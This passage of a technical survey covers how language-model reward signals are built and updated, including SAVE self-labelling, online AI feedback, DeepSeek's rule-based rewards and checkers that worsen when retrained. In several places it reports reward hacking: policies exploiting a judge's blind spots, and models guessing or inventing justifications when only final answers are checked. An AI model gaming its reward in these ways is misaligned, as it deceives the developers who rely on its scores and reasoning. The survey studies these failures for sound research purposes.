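At each step, the policy generates a group of responses to every prompt. SAVE treats responses with a positive advantage as good and those with a negative advantage as bad. It discards responses too close to the average, as well as prompts left with only good or only bad responses. It then trains the reward model to score the good responses further above V(x) and the bad ones further below it. Finally, it moves V(x) towards the group's average score and updates the policy with the new scores.

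The filter loosens during training. With an initial margin of 0.2, for example, SAVE at first discards responses within 0.41 points of V(x), but after the first fifth of training it keeps every response.

Wang, Wu and colleagues started from a 3-billion-parameter reward model that already performed well and trained it alongside a 4-billion-parameter policy. The table gives average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks.

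| Reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before SAVE | 76.0 |
| Further training on fixed comparisons | 76.4 |
| SAVE | 77.3 |
| SAVE, with the policy frozen | 76.5 |
| Highest-scoring response paired with the lowest | 76.1 |
| Group average in place of a learned V(x) | 68.6 |

With a weaker 3-billion-parameter policy, SAVE reached 76.7. Training a new 4-billion-parameter policy with the improved reward model raised its win rate on Arena-Hard from 31.9% to 33.9%, while training it with the original reward model lowered the rate to 30.2%.

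One objection to SAVE is that its labels come from the reward model it is meant to correct. For example, the reward model above scores a, b and c at 1.10, 0 and 3, and the starting policy produces each response equally often, so the average score is 1.37. SAVE therefore labels the bad response c as good and labels a and b as bad, then trains the reward model to separate them further, whereas human labels would have ranked c below a and b.

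The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, training a policy leads it towards responses that are hard for the reward model to judge. One condition is that policy training increases the reward model's errors. But finding a response that the reward model misjudges does not provide the correct label for it.

The benchmark labels did not come from the reward model, so the gain is not circular. A reward model that is usually right may learn something useful from its clearer judgements and apply it elsewhere. But the benchmarks do not test the policy's own samples, where self-labelling is riskiest. The process also seems fragile, since setting the dividing line differently turned a gain of 1.3 points into a loss of 7.4 (last row of the table).

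### Direct losses on new samples

Direct methods can also use new judgements. In iterative DPO, a judge labels the current policy's responses before each round of training. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes an open recipe for this kind of training, which at the time had been studied much less than DPO on fixed data. It explains that the method helps partly because the new samples ease the out-of-distribution problem.

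Online AI feedback, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024, collects new labels at every training step. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes it, the current policy generates two responses to a prompt, a language model chooses between them, and the policy immediately trains on the result. The loss can be DPO, IPO or SLiC.

New samples address the main weakness of direct training, since a response that gains too much probability will soon appear in a pair and receive a label. The quality of the policy then depends on the judge's accuracy. In the three-response example, suppose DPO receives enough new labels to reach its optimum. If the labels come from annotators who follow the true scores, the average true reward is 0.67, compared with 0.27 for DPO on the original comparisons alone. If they come from a language model that overrates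 response c by four points, the average is −0.70, the same as for RLHF with a reward model that makes that error.

Even without a reward model, the judge must accurately assess responses that the policy has only just begun to write. Wang and colleagues likewise point out in their survey of reward hacking that, with AI feedback in general, the policy can learn to exploit the blind spots of the language model that judges it.

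A large language model may well generalise better than a small reward model, as DeepSeek-R1 did on RM-Bench, but it costs more to run. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) objects to relying on binary preferences from a language model and to using losses designed for fixed data. It proposes training on numerical rewards for the policy's new responses instead.

Sampling from the current policy also does little to discover good responses that the policy rarely writes. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) adds a term to the DPO loss that encourages exploration when new labels are available and discourages it when they are not, because trying unfamiliar responses is risky unless someone will judge them.

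### Rewards from rules and tests

For some tasks, a program can judge every response. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, combined such checks with a learned reward model in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). For mathematics problems with a definite answer, the model had to put its result in a box so that a rule could check it. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code on test cases. DeepSeek used rules wherever it could because they are hard to manipulate.

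DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, entirely on two rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for reasoning because "neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". Repeatedly retraining a reward model would also have required a lot of computation and complicated the training process.

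A reliable check allowed DeepSeek to train for 10,400 steps with a KL coefficient of only 0.001, replacing the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. The KL penalty therefore did little to keep the policy near its starting point. With a learned reward, that would invite over-optimisation, but a correct rule for comparing final answers is as accurate on the policy's last response as on its first.

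Rule-based rewards can still miss problems that the rules do not check for. Wang and colleagues note that rewards for final answers leave the reasoning unchecked, so a model can guess or invent a justification. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. When training DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

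Open-ended answers have no such check, but developers can divide quality into simpler criteria. *AutoRule* (2025) extracts rules from preference data and rewards a policy for following them. In one test, the win rate of a policy trained with ordinary GRPO began to fall after 52 steps, while AutoRule's stayed high. Each measurement used only 128 examples, and one of the three methods without extracted rules also kept its win rate.

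### When new data make a checker worse

Updating a checker on the policy's latest responses can make the checker worse. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies tasks with two requirements, such as giving the correct answer and putting it in a box. Suppose a developer has a separate checker for the box and tests how well it distinguishes successful responses from failures. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that the checker scores a random success above a random failure, with ties counted as half.

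Let q be the proportion of failures that do have a box. A perfect box checker ranks every success above a failure without a box, but it ties with the rest. Its AUC is therefore

(1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2

As the policy learns to use the box, nearly all remaining failures are wrong answers in boxes, so the perfect checker looks useless. The table shows this for a policy trained on school mathematics problems.

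| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a box | 42% | 98% |
| Responses with a box and the right answer | 30% | 65% |
| Failures with a box (q) | 16% | 96% |
| AUC of a perfect box checker | 0.92 | 0.52 |

A developer who sees the AUC fall may retrain the checker on recent responses. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on another task, where language models designed programs to process heart signals within limits on time and memory. Small checkers for those limits had an initial AUC of 1.00 on the original policies' designs. After they were retrained on the trained policies' designs, with overall success as the label, their AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.91.

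Correct labels for the resource limits prevented most of this damage, but in one of four settings the AUC still fell to 0.77. The trained policies rarely broke the limits, so their designs included few of the violations the checker had to detect. Adding designs from the original policies to the correctly labelled data kept the AUC at 1.00 in all four settings.

The experiments used small checkers and did not continue training a policy with the updated checkers, so the damage might differ for a large reward model. They still support keeping old comparisons when adding new ones, as Bai's team and Meta did.

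### Where developers use each kind of reward

Published recipes combine these methods. For the first four versions of Llama 2's chat model, Meta used rejection sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of several responses and the policy is trained to imitate it. For the fifth, Meta added PPO after rejection sampling. Meta later used DPO for Llama 3 Instruct. *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, describes four stages with different sources of feedback.

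| Stage | Training | Source of examples or rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supervised fine-tuning | Thousands of examples of readable reasoning |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning | Rules, and a reward for consistent language |
| 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Selected samples from the model, and data for other tasks such as writing |
| 4 | Reinforcement learning | Rules for reasoning, learned reward models for general requests |

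The last stage used two learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. For helpfulness, DeepSeek-V3 replaced human annotators and judged each pair of responses four times, in random order. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear average difference and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses, which left 66,000 pairs. For safety, it used 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

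Rubrics, which score a response on several written criteria, have since become another option for open-ended tasks. Cieślak and Łubiński cite work from 2026 that adds up these scores to reward a policy's new samples. They also cite a finding that many criteria become uninformative once the policy satisfies them, so rubrics may also need updating as the policy improves.

DeepSeek did not update its learned reward models while the policy trained on preferences in the last stage. It limited that training to the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that training on preference rewards for longer could lead to reward hacking.
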